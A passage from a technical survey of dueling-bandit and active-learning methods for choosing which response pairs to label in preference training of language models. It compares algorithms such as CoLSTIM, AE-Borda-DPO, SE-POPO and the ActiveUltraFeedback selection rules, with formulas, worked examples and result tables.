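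Assuming a linear reward function removes K from the bound. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) assumes that utility is a weighted sum of d features. Its algorithm, CoLSTIM, fits the weights to all the results so far. It then adds random noise to each item's estimated utility, with more noise for items whose estimates are more uncertain, and picks the item with the highest total. It then picks the opponent with the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating the first item, much as Relative Upper Confidence Bound does.

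With d features and T rounds, CoLSTIM's regret, measured in utility, is at most on the order of d√T × log T, or √(dT) × log T if the features vary enough. No algorithm can improve on the order of √(dT) in general, which is about 3,200 for ten features and a million rounds. The same lower bound applies to weak regret, which counts only the better item in each pair.

In simulations with 50 items and ten features, CoLSTIM had the lowest regret of the methods tested. Double Thompson Sampling, which ignores features, did hardly better than choosing pairs at random. The features changed at random in every round, so an item's past wins did not help predict whether it would win the next. The same problem arises with language models, because every new prompt brings new responses.

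### Saturated comparisons

CoLSTIM's bound hides a factor that depends on the slope of the link function. For the logistic function, this slope is p(1 − p), which is also how much information a comparison provides about the difference in reward.

| Difference in reward | Chance that the better response wins | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

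A comparison is saturated when its outcome is so predictable that it provides almost no information. Suppose the true difference between two responses is 6 but the learner estimates 8. It predicts that the weaker response will win an average of 0.3 times in 1,000 comparisons, while the true average is 2.5. The learner would need hundreds of comparisons to detect the error. If the true difference were 0 and the estimate were 2, the learner would predict 119 wins in 1,000 for the response it rates lower, and that response would win about 500. The error is the same size, but each comparison would provide about 155 times as much evidence against the estimate.

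*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how this affects the theory. If rewards lie between −R and R, the rewards of two responses can differ by as much as 2R. Many proofs use the smallest slope this allows, so their regret bounds contain the factor 2 + e^(2R) + e^(−2R), which is about 9.5 when R is 1 and about 22,000 when R is 5.

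Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing the opponent more carefully. Their algorithm, SI-CDB, works like this:

1. Fit a reward function to all the results so far, and pick the response a with the highest estimated reward.
2. Find all the reward functions that fit the results nearly as well.
3. Give each possible opponent b a score, which is its estimated reward plus twice the largest amount by which one of these functions would reduce a's lead over b. Pick the opponent with the highest score.

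Suppose the estimated rewards are 4 for a, 3 for b and −3 for c. One plausible reward function would reduce a's lead over b by 1.5, and another would reduce a's lead over c by 3. The scores are 3 + 2 × 1.5 = 6 for b and −3 + 2 × 3 = 3 for c. The algorithm picks b, even though c's reward is more uncertain, because b's reward is more likely to be close to a's.

For a linear reward with d features, the regret is at most on the order of

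d√(RT) + d²R² × e^(4R)

apart from logarithmic factors. The exponential no longer multiplies √T, so it matters less as the number of rounds grows. But it can still dominate for a very long time. With five features, R = 1 and a million rounds, the first term is about 5,000 and the second is of similar size. With R = 5, the second term is about 300 billion, and the first doesn't overtake it until about 10^21 rounds. The paper contains no experiments, and each round requires a search over all responses and all plausible reward functions, which would be expensive for a language model.

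The argument behind the algorithm is useful even without the bound. If the opponent is much worse than the first response, the comparison is saturated, even when the first response is the best possible one. The choice of opponent therefore matters even if developers care only about the quality of the first response, which is what users will eventually see.

### The contextual Borda function

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, study a version of the problem in which the learner also chooses the prompt. The learner is judged only on its final policy. That policy's shortfall is the largest gap on any prompt between the best available reward and the reward of the policy's response. A policy that answers 999 prompts perfectly and one badly therefore has a large shortfall, even though its average gap is small.

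The method reduces each comparison to a score for a single response. The contextual Borda function is

f(x,a) = the average of σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)) over responses b drawn uniformly at random

The function f(x,a) is the Borda score of response a among all the responses to prompt x, except that the random opponent may be a itself. If a prompt has three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, their scores are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. As in the Borda reduction, a learner can estimate f(x,a) by comparing a with random opponents, without estimating the reward first.

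The learner cannot repeat this for every prompt and response, so Mehta and colleagues use kernel ridge regression, a method that fits a smooth function to noisy data. A kernel is a formula for how similar two prompt–response pairs are. A win for one response raises the estimates for similar responses to similar prompts. The estimates are least certain for pairs unlike any the learner has scored. Every pair gets an estimate with an upper and a lower bound.

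### How AE-Borda picks a prompt and a response

AE-Borda, where AE stands for active exploration, starts with some random comparisons and then repeats these steps:

1. For each prompt, find the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound among its responses. The best achievable score lies between the two.
2. Pick the prompt for which these two numbers are furthest apart.
3. Pick the response to that prompt with the highest upper bound.
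4. Draw an opponent uniformly at random, have someone compare the two, and update the estimates.

When the budget runs out, the final policy gives each prompt the response with the highest lower bound from any round. This is a cautious choice, although the algorithm collects data optimistically.

Suppose there are two prompts with two responses each:

| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
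| Prompt 1, first response | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Prompt 1, second response | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Prompt 2, first response | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Prompt 2, second response | 0.10 | 0.65 |

The best score for prompt 1 is between 0.50 and 0.90, a range of 0.40. For prompt 2 it is between 0.70 and 0.80, a range of 0.10. AE-Borda therefore picks prompt 1 and its first response. Choosing the most uncertain response would instead select the second response to prompt 2, which has the widest interval. Learning more about that response would not improve the policy, because its upper bound is below the other response's lower bound, so it cannot be the best one.

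Wu and colleagues point out that choosing opponents at random makes Borda regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This regret does not matter here because the goal is a good final policy, and paid annotators, not users, read the poor responses during collection. The important quantity is how much information each comparison provides, which saturation can reduce when the opponent is random.

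### The worst-case bound

Mehta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's shortfall after T comparisons is at most on the order of

L × (M + Φ × √ln(1/δ)) / √T

Here M limits how irregular the reward and Borda functions can be, L converts a difference in Borda score into a difference in reward, and Φ is the most information T observations could provide about the reward function.

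The bound covers every prompt because of how AE-Borda chooses prompts. If all the confidence bounds hold, the policy's shortfall in Borda score on any prompt is at most the gap between that prompt's highest upper bound and highest lower bound. AE-Borda always picks the prompt with the largest gap, so that gap limits the shortfall on every prompt. The gap is no wider than the confidence interval for the response AE-Borda picks, and the next comparison narrows that interval. The average width of these intervals shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

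How useful this guarantee is depends on Φ. For a linear reward with d features, Φ is on the order of d × ln T. With five features, Φ/√T is about 0.46 after 10,000 comparisons and 0.26 after 40,000. For the squared-exponential kernel, which allows a much wider range of smooth functions, Φ is on the order of (ln T)^(d+1). In five dimensions, Φ/√T doesn't fall below 1 until about 10^20 comparisons, ignoring constants. The guarantee is polynomial in T, but it is of no practical use for a flexible reward function with many inputs.

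The proof also requires a known limit M on the irregularity of both the reward and the Borda function, whereas the usual assumption covers only the reward. To check how restrictive this is, the team generated 1,000 random reward functions for each of six combinations of prompt and response dimensions. When prompts had at least one dimension, the Borda function was smoother than the reward in 89% to 100% of cases. With a single fixed prompt and one-dimensional responses, it was smoother in only 16%. The extra assumption therefore seems mild for functions like those simulated, although nobody can measure M for real preferences in advance.

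L is a more serious problem because the logistic link function saturates. Mehta and colleagues note that a suitable L exists for this function, which is true if rewards stay within a fixed range. But L can be as large as the inverse of the function's smallest slope, which is about 22,000 for rewards between −5 and 5.

Suppose the best response has a reward of 6, the second best has 5, and almost all the others have 0. The top two have Borda scores of about 0.998 and 0.993, so a difference of 1 in reward becomes a difference of 0.004 in Borda score. A learner would need about 14 direct comparisons between the two to be 95% sure which is better. If it compared them with random opponents instead, it would need about 2,000 comparisons for each response. Random opponents are therefore much less informative than direct comparisons when most responses are far worse than the top two, although they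 were almost as informative for noisy judgements.

### Synthetic tests

Mehta and colleagues first tested AE-Borda on simulated comparisons. They generated ten random smooth reward functions, each with a one-dimensional prompt and a one-dimensional response, and used the Bradley–Terry model to decide which response won each comparison. Each run began with 25 random comparisons and continued to a total of 500.

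The experiments compared three ways to collect the data. The first chose prompts and responses at random, the second chose prompts at random but responses by the highest upper bound, and the third was AE-Borda. All three used the same cautious rule for the final policy. AE-Borda had the lowest shortfall on both the median prompt and the worst prompt. Since the second method differed from AE-Borda only in how it chose prompts, the gap between their results measures the benefit of AE-Borda's prompt selection over random selection.

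These were favourable conditions, with a single smooth reward function and only two inputs. The results confirm that the rule works as intended when its assumptions roughly hold.

### Changes for a language model

A language model requires four changes, which turn the algorithm into AE-Borda-DPO.

Mehta and colleagues draw opponents from the reference model, the frozen copy of the starting model that DPO uses for comparison. The score of a response is then its chance of beating an ordinary answer from that model. An opponent drawn uniformly from all sequences of words would be gibberish, and almost any real answer would beat it.

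**Training.** The team uses DPO, in which the language model itself implies a reward. For each response, this is

γ × log(probability of the response now / its probability under the reference model)

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses are compared. The constant γ, which was 0.1 in the experiments, controls how far training may move the model from its starting point.

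The confidence bounds of kernel regression are not available for a large neural network, so the team estimates uncertainty with dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero. They added a dropout layer with a 5% rate near the end of the network. Running the same response through the network several times gives slightly different probabilities for each word or word fragment, and the spread of their logarithms measures the uncertainty. The team sets the upper and lower bounds four standard deviations from the mean and adds them up over the whole response, so longer responses tend to have wider bounds.

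Updating a large model after every comparison would be slow, so the algorithm works in batches. It draws 96 prompts at a time and generates several responses to each from the current model and several opponents from the reference model. It keeps the 32 prompts whose best achievable score is most uncertain. For each, it pairs the response that has the highest upper bound with a random opponent. A judge compares the two responses in each pair, and the model takes one DPO training step before the next batch.

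The worst-case bound does not cover these changes, and the true score is not guaranteed to lie within four standard deviations of the dropout estimate. Mehta and colleagues tested whether dropout measures anything useful on 20,560 clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The estimated log probabilities varied most for incorrect answers. They varied less for correct ones, except when the model abstained, in which case the correct answer was uncertain too. The team concludes that the estimates are at least correlated with the model's knowledge. Correlation alone is not enough for AE-Borda-DPO, because it uses the estimates to decide which prompts to label.

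### Eight language-model experiments

The team ran eight experiments with three models, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Prompts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Requests that call for helpful or harmless answers | GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit posts in 18 categories | GPT-2, Llama-3-8B |
| Haikus | 28,000 requests for a haiku with given details | GPT-2, Llama-3-8B |
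| Jeopardy! | Quiz questions, from a set of 217,000 | GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B |

Every model first trained on examples of good responses, then with DPO on comparisons chosen by either AE-Borda-DPO or uniform random selection. GPT-4o mini labelled the comparisons. The larger GPT-4o judged how often the trained model's responses were better than the starting model's, comparing each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

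On the first three datasets, AE-Borda-DPO had a higher win rate than uniform selection, especially late in training. Mehta and colleagues report gains of up to about 13%, but describe the results as noisy, with large standard errors, because they could run each experiment only a few times. It is encouraging that the results point in the same direction across models and datasets, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

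The Jeopardy! experiments tested whether a model would learn to give no answer when it would otherwise be wrong. The labels favoured a correct answer over no answer, and no answer over a wrong one. Models trained with AE-Borda-DPO withheld wrong answers more often than those trained with uniform selection, though still rarely. With either method, models almost never withheld a correct answer. Neither method made models much better at answering, which the team expected, since training on some trivia questions doesn't supply the facts needed for others.

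The experiments change the choice of prompts and the choice of responses at the same time, so they don't show which change helps. They also count only labels, not computation. AE-Borda-DPO generates responses to three times as many prompts as it sends to the judge, and runs them through the network repeatedly. The extra computation is worthwhile when a medical specialist provides the labels, but not when another language model provides them for a cent or two each.

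A variant called AE-DPO works with existing datasets, in which the pairs are fixed in advance. The Borda version is unsuitable for such data because the starting model has already trained on the preferred responses. If it had learned them perfectly, its responses would win every comparison, and it could learn nothing more from the labels. AE-DPO instead chooses prompts using bounds on the reward that the language model implies. In tests with Llama-7B, it did better late in training than uniform selection and than selecting prompts with the most variable log probabilities, although the results were again noisy. The benefit may therefore come from focusing on prompts whose best achievable value is uncertain, whether or not the algorithm measures that value with a Borda score.

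### When the reference model almost always loses

Opponents drawn from the reference model are plausible at first, but the trained model gradually surpasses them. Once it wins nearly every comparison, further improvement barely changes its win rate.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, tested this with a version of Llama-3-8B trained by DPO in several rounds. In the first setting, both responses came from the latest version of the model. In the second, one came from the latest version and one from the starting model. Win rates against the starting model were 86.95% in the first setting and 86.83% in the second after two rounds, and 91.24% and 89.44% after three. The difference is small, but a win rate against a weak opponent can hide differences in quality. Between the second and third rounds, the distribution of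 rewards hardly changed in the second setting and changed much more in the first.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent at intervals. Within each interval, it aims to maximise the win rate against a fixed model, which is a Borda score with that model as the opponent distribution. A high score against a poor opponent proves that a response is better than the opponent by a reasonable margin, but not that it is close to the best. The improved model therefore becomes the next opponent. If the rewards span a range of R, about R such steps produce an opponent good enough to reveal the remaining differences.

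The number of comparisons needed then grows as R^7 instead of exponentially. This is a big improvement in theory, but R^7 is larger than e^R until R reaches about 21. The main experiment used a reward model as the judge. On prompts like those used in training, SE-POPO's win rate after three rounds was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for an earlier exploration method and 72.4% for ordinary DPO run in rounds.

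AE-Borda-DPO could update its opponents in the same way. Mehta and colleagues did not test this, so their experiments don't show how much the fixed reference model limited the later stages of training.

### When the Borda score and the reward agree

AE-Borda looks for the response with the highest Borda score, but its guarantee is about reward, so the same response must maximize both. It does if everyone shares one reward function, because Borda scores then rank responses in the same order as their hidden rewards. This is true for any opponent distribution, so a developer can draw opponents from the reference model instead of uniformly, or change the distribution during training, without changing which response has the highest Borda score.

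If annotators disagree, they may not share a reward function, in which case the premise fails. In the example from Siththaranjan and colleagues with average utilities of 6, 2.8 and 2, the second response has the highest Borda score, and more comparisons would only make AE-Borda more likely to choose it. Including the annotator's identity in the context would restore the premise for each person separately, but the chatbot would then need the identity of the person it was answering.

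The choice of opponents matters here too, because a different mix can put a different response first, as it did with the five judges. Switching to opponents from the reference model may therefore change the goal, as well as making the comparisons more informative.

The original AE-Borda scores only the response it chose, so it estimates a Borda score with fixed opponents even when annotators disagree. AE-Borda-DPO instead fits the language model to both responses in every pair, so the ranking it learns can depend on which responses the algorithm chose to test, as with any Bradley–Terry fit to unevenly sampled data.

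The eight experiments do not test how much this matters, because GPT-4o mini provided all the training labels. A single judge is much closer to having one reward function than a group of people with different needs is. A test with several human annotators per prompt would show whether AE-Borda-DPO still improves on uniform selection when annotators disagree, and whose preferences the trained model reflects.

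## Whether low-regret comparisons make good training data

AE-Borda-DPO makes no effort to spare its judge poor responses, but many other methods for collecting preference data borrow dueling-bandit algorithms that researchers designed to keep regret low. Such an algorithm will produce good training data only if three premises hold:

- Showing people poor responses is costly.
- Comparisons among the best responses are the most useful ones for training.
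- The learner's uncertainty estimates are sound enough to show which responses might be the best.

These premises suit a search engine that tests ranking methods on its users. Bad results annoy users, the company only needs to know which method is best, and counts of wins and losses provide the confidence bounds. Each premise is open to doubt when the goal is to train a language model.

### Who bears the cost of a poor response

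A poor response gives a live user worse service, but a paid annotator can judge it for the same fee as a good one. The cost of an AI judge likewise depends on the responses' length, not their quality. Regret therefore measures a harm that doesn't occur when annotators or AI judges compare the responses. Minimising regret also favours comparing the best response with itself, which wastes a label.

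Even so, a collector who pays by the label might want to avoid poor responses if comparisons among good ones made better training data.

### Nine ways to choose a pair

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested this by building datasets with nine selection rules and training the same language model on each. Their pipeline works like this:

1. Thirty language models answer each prompt. They come from 12 families and range from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.
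2. An ensemble of 20 small neural networks predicts a reward for every response. The average is the estimate and the standard deviation is the uncertainty. The upper and lower bounds lie one or two standard deviations from the average.
3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses.
4. A large language model, Qwen3-235B, scores each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. The response with the higher average becomes the preferred one.
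5. After every 64 prompts, the ensemble trains again on the results so far.

Each prompt contributes one pair, which gives about 60,000 pairs in the main experiment. These are the rules:

| Rule | Pair it picks | Responses judged per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 2 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random responses, and one of the other three at random | 4 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30 | 30 |
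| DeltaQwen | The responses of a large and a very small Qwen 3 model, with the large model's always preferred | 0 |
| InfoMax | The pair whose win probability has the widest confidence interval | 2 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | The responses with the highest rewards in two separate random draws | 2 |
| MaxMinLCB | The response with the best worst-case chance against any rival, and the rival against which that chance is lowest | 2 |
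| Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) | The response with the highest reward in one random draw, and the one with the lowest in another | 2 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair in which one response's upper bound exceeds the other's lower bound by the most | 2 |

InfoMax, Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits. DRTS and DeltaUCB are the team's own rules, and both are meant to pick pairs of responses with a large gap in quality. The team uses a simplified version of Double Thompson Sampling that draws a reward for each response from between that response's bounds, instead of drawing a win probability for each pair. If it picks the same response twice, it tries again.

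Suppose a prompt has four responses with these bounds on their rewards:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Upper bound | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 | −0.6 |

MaxMinLCB picks A and B, and Double Thompson Sampling nearly always does too, because only A or B could be the best response. InfoMax picks B and C because B's chance of beating C could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.96. DeltaUCB picks A and D. DRTS pairs D with either A or B.

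### Results under DPO

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset with DPO, and separately trained a reward model from the same starting point. The second column below gives the gain in average score on four tests covering mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and open-ended requests. The starting model scored 0.506 out of 1. The third column gives the gain on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, from a starting score of 0.290. The last two columns give the judge's average scores for the responses in the data.

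| Rule | Gain with DPO | Gain for reward model | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.036 | 0.287 | 4.75 | 3.81 |
| MaxMin | 0.111 | 0.318 | 4.93 | 1.61 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.100 | 4.55 | 2.92 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.230 | 4.86 | 4.68 |
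| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |

Double Thompson Sampling gained half as much as random pairs, while DeltaUCB and DRTS, the two rules designed to find large gaps, gained more than twice as much. The open-ended test strongly affects these averages, but the order is the same without it, with gains of 0.019 for Double Thompson Sampling, 0.036 for random pairs, 0.067 for DeltaUCB and 0.083 for DRTS. The pattern also held for three other sets of prompts, the largest of which had 272,000 prompts.

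Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection for their own two rules with five random seeds. The average gains with DPO were 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, a little lower than in the table but still far above random pairs. For reward models, the averages fell to 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the single run with random pairs. The gains may have dropped because the team had tried 12 combinations of settings for each rule that uses the ensemble and kept the best, whereas random selection had no settings to tune. The advantage over random pairs is therefore well supported for DPO but may not be real for reward models.

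The team also claims equal or better results with one sixth of the data. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed models trained on 60,000 pairs from random selection, the UltraFeedback rule or the dueling-bandit rules. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed 40,000 pairs to match results from the full original dataset.

Using fewer labels doesn't necessarily reduce computation, because the rules need 30 responses per prompt and discard 28. The team estimates that generating 30 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and judging two per prompt takes about 107 GPU-hours, while generating and judging two responses to each of 60,000 prompts takes about 80. So with an AI judge, labeling fewer pairs doesn't save enough computation to make up for generating the extra responses. At Banerjee and colleagues' figure of $1.30 per human label, 50,000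 fewer labels would save $65,000.

The label count also leaves out the many comparisons that the ensemble's starting point, a reward model from the Skywork project, had already been trained on. In a specialist field with no such model to start from, the early choices of pairs would probably be worse.

### Why two strong answers teach little

Double Thompson Sampling found good responses, as intended. According to Melikidze and colleagues, the problem is that it then compared them with each other. The average gap between the preferred and rejected responses was only 0.27 points, compared with 0.96 for random pairs and 2.78 for DRTS.

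Another of their experiments, which kept the rule the same but changed which models supplied the responses, supports this explanation. DRTS gained 0.112 with all 30 models. With only the 15 largest, its gain fell to 0.017, lower than that of Double Thompson Sampling. The gain was 0.073 with the 15 smallest and 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest. DRTS evidently needs weak responses as well as strong ones.

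The idea of looking for large gaps comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), in which Geng, Ivison and colleagues argue that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if neither is as good as the model's own. In a simple demonstration, they used a model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer before training. When they trained it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, the average rose to 81. Training it to imitate the three-heading answers reduced the average to 4.4. When both answers had three headings, DPO had almost no effect.

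Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets by pairing responses from larger and smaller models in the same family. The trained model's performance improved as the average quality gap between paired responses grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing responses from a 72-billion-parameter model with those from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the trained model worse than before training. The researchers suspect that when both responses are much better than the model's own, DPO can teach the model to avoid good behaviour.

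Geng and colleagues' threshold doesn't carry over directly to ActiveUltraFeedback, where random pairs had a gap of 0.96 and still did poorly. They always treated the larger model's response as the better one, so pairs in which it was worse reduced their average gap. In ActiveUltraFeedback, the gap is always between the judge's winner and loser, so it can't be negative.

These results seem to contradict the principle that even matches are the most informative because DPO uses a pair for more than finding out which response is better. The pair is also an example of what to write and what to avoid, so it can be an excellent training example even if its label was never in doubt, as long as the two responses differ in a way worth learning.

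Such pairs may not need a judge. DeltaQwen used no labels and had the highest gain under DPO. In the earlier study, training an 8-billion-parameter model on responses from a 3-billion-parameter model paired with those from a 1.5-billion one raised its average score from 57.2 to 63.4. A standard dataset with about $10,000 worth of labels from GPT-4o raised it to 63.0. Assuming that the larger model's response is better works for common tasks, where GPT-4o agreed 80.5% of the time, but it may fail in a field that neither model knows well.

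In the headings experiment, the model turned nearly every word into a heading, far beyond anything in its training data. If the better responses in a dataset also tend to be longer or more flattering, DPO could exaggerate those features too.

### Reward models and other training methods

A reward model has to rank responses of every kind, so it benefits from varied data. This would explain why random pairs did well on RewardBench 2, while DeltaQwen, which always compares the same two models, did so badly. Double Thompson Sampling also did worse than random pairs on this benchmark.

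The results also change with the training method. The team repeated the experiment with IPO, which trains towards a high win rate against a fixed model, and SimPO, which adjusts for the length of each response.

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.036 | 0.135 | 0.181 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
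| Double Thompson Sampling | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |

Random pairs with SimPO did better than any rule with DPO, so the choice of training method can matter more than the choice of pairs. With SimPO, DRTS led random pairs by only 0.015, about as much as results vary between random seeds. Some low-regret rules recovered, but MaxMinLCB stayed near zero. Double Thompson Sampling recovered unevenly with SimPO, doing very well on open-ended requests but falling by 0.147 on following instructions and by 0.058 on mathematics. The rules that recovered needed large datasets, while DRTS and DeltaUCB came close to their best results with far fewer pairs.

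None of these experiments used human annotators. The AI judge agreed with human labels 62.7% of the time on a set of open-ended answers. It also scored each response separately, so its preferences could not form a cycle. As with AE-Borda-DPO, the experiments used a single judge, so they don't show whose preferences a model would learn when annotators disagree.

### Whether the uncertainty estimates are sound

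A dueling bandit uses counts of wins to compute confidence bounds with a known chance of error. A reward model has no such counts for a new response. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model produces a single score and no estimate of uncertainty. An ensemble of reward models gives an estimate based on how much its members disagree.

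That disagreement can be meaningless. Suppose one member gives two responses rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 11 and 10. Both members predict the same chance that the first response wins, but the standard deviation of each response's reward across the two members is about 7. *RewardUQ* (2026) warns that developers often overlook this problem. ActiveUltraFeedback reduces it by penalising rewards far from zero. It also keeps each member close to its own random starting point so that the members stay different.

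Even then, the bounds on a pair may be too wide. The pipeline combines one response's upper bound with the other's lower bound, as if the two errors were always in opposite directions. If the ensemble's members tend to overrate or underrate both responses together, the difference between the two is more certain than these bounds imply. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* notes that the labels can also make the model's confidence less reliable, because a pair can get the same label whether 51% or 99% of people would choose that way.

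In ActiveUltraFeedback, the estimates were good enough to find high- and low-scoring responses. DRTS's preferred and rejected responses averaged 4.75 and 1.97, close to the 4.93 and 1.61 that MaxMin obtained by judging all 30 responses. Double Thompson Sampling also found strong responses, so bad uncertainty estimates cannot be the main reason it failed under DPO. But the team chose the width of the bounds by how well the trained models scored, which doesn't establish that the true reward lies inside them with any particular probability. The guarantees of the original bandit algorithms therefore don't apply.

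InfoMax relies most heavily on the uncertainty estimates, and it mostly picked small, older models. Their responses are sometimes excellent and often bad, so their rewards are hard to predict. Learning to predict these rewards may help a reward model, but InfoMax's choices gave DPO few good responses to learn from.

### Designing a batch in advance

Optimal experimental design chooses which pairs to compare based on how the labels will be used. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) use it to directly optimize the quality of the final DPO model. Their method chooses all the pairs before labeling begins, which suits projects that send work to annotators in large batches.

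They measure quality as average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With n labels, the trained model's shortfall from the best achievable quality is on the order of

tr(I × Σ⁻¹) / n

Here Σ measures how much the chosen pairs reveal about each direction the model's parameters could move in, and I measures how much a move in that direction changes the model's responses. The trace, tr, sums over all directions. The best design assigns more labels to directions that matter more. Suppose two independent directions have importances of 16 and 1. Splitting the labels equally gives a total of 16/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 34. Assigning 80% of them to the first direction gives 16/0.8 + 1/0.2 = 25, so the same quality takes about a quarter fewer labels.

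Han and colleagues proved that, for a given choice of pairs, no training method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. But the constant hides some important effects. The formula has no p(1 − p) term, so it counts a predictable comparison as being as informative as an even one. The ideal design also depends on the best model's parameters, which nobody knows in advance, so the researchers use the starting model's parameters instead and show that this works if the two are close enough.

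In a simulation with 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, the design reduced the shortfall by 4% to 44% compared with an earlier design aimed at ranking accuracy, and by 58% to 61% compared with a one-batch version of ActiveDPO. Comparing the responses that the starting model was most likely to write did poorly. Those responses were not necessarily the best, so the result is a reason for caution about choosing responses by how likely the model is to write them, but not direct evidence against comparing good responses.

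The team also trained Pythia-2.8B on half or 60% of the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The model had a higher win rate when the team used the design to choose the comparisons than when it chose them arbitrarily. Arbitrary choice is a weak baseline, and the team didn't test a rule for finding large gaps.

### Near-ties, and when to ask

For reward models, Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, advise nearly the opposite of the rules that select pairs with large gaps. They want a reward model to predict the winner of every pair correctly, and the hardest pairs to predict are those whose responses are almost equally good.

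Their simpler algorithm keeps a confidence interval for the difference in reward between the two responses in each pair. It asks about the pair with the highest value of

half the interval's width − the size of the estimated difference

Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 2.0 ± 1.5 and another has 0.3 ± 0.8. Subtracting each difference from its uncertainty gives −0.5 and 0.5, so the algorithm selects the second pair. A G-optimal design, which targets the widest interval, would select the first pair, although its winner is already clear. In an example with ten independent pairs, where one has a difference of 0.1 and the others have a difference of 1, the number of labels falls from about 1,000 to 110, ignoring constants and logarithms.

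This advantage depends on treating all mistakes as equally serious. If two responses are almost equally good, a reward model that misranks them does little harm, yet such pairs use the most labels. Zhao and Jun report better results than earlier methods on real preference data, but they leave open how a more accurate reward model affects the language model trained with it.

The same idea can limit the number of questions in a live service. The chatbot answers every user but asks for a comparison only when the interval for the difference between two responses includes zero. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features and the best response always leads by at least Δ, the chatbot collects on the order of d²/Δ² labels, however many users it serves. With ten features and a lead of 0.5, that is 400 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. An ordinary low-regret algorithm would collect feedback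 in every round.

This kind of service can keep both regret and labelling costs low, but most of its labels will be for pairs of good responses that are hard to tell apart. A developer who later reuses these labels for DPO may therefore have the same problem as with Double Thompson Sampling.

### Exploration during training

In online training, the model writes new responses as it improves, and a judge compares them. An exploration bonus rewards the model for trying kinds of response for which it has little data. Earlier bonuses, including the one in SE-POPO, average over responses that the current model would write. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a few unlucky results can make the model stop producing a promising kind of response, and it then gets no data to correct the mistake.

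Their bonus depends on which comparisons the model has already seen. If ψ is the list of differences between two responses' features, the bonus is based on

b = γ × √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

where V sums up the feature differences in all past comparisons and γ sets the strength. If only one feature differs, by 1 unit each time, and V starts at 1, then b is 0.5γ after three comparisons and 0.1γ after 99. Training maximises the usual DPO objective plus a term that increases with b. Zhang and colleagues report consistent improvements over several earlier methods. Their guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, while in practice the features come from inside the language model.

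A bonus can also direct exploration toward the wrong comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that some existing methods explore inefficiently because of how they choose the responses to compare. It proposes a method that targets uncertainty about the reward differences that matter most for improving the model. The analysis covers a fixed list of responses with no prompts, a much simpler setting than a real chatbot's.

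*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest savings in labels. The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model online, using an ensemble to estimate the reward model's uncertainty and guide the choice of responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the model matched one trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance. The team expects a 1,000-fold saving with a million labels, but this is an extrapolation.

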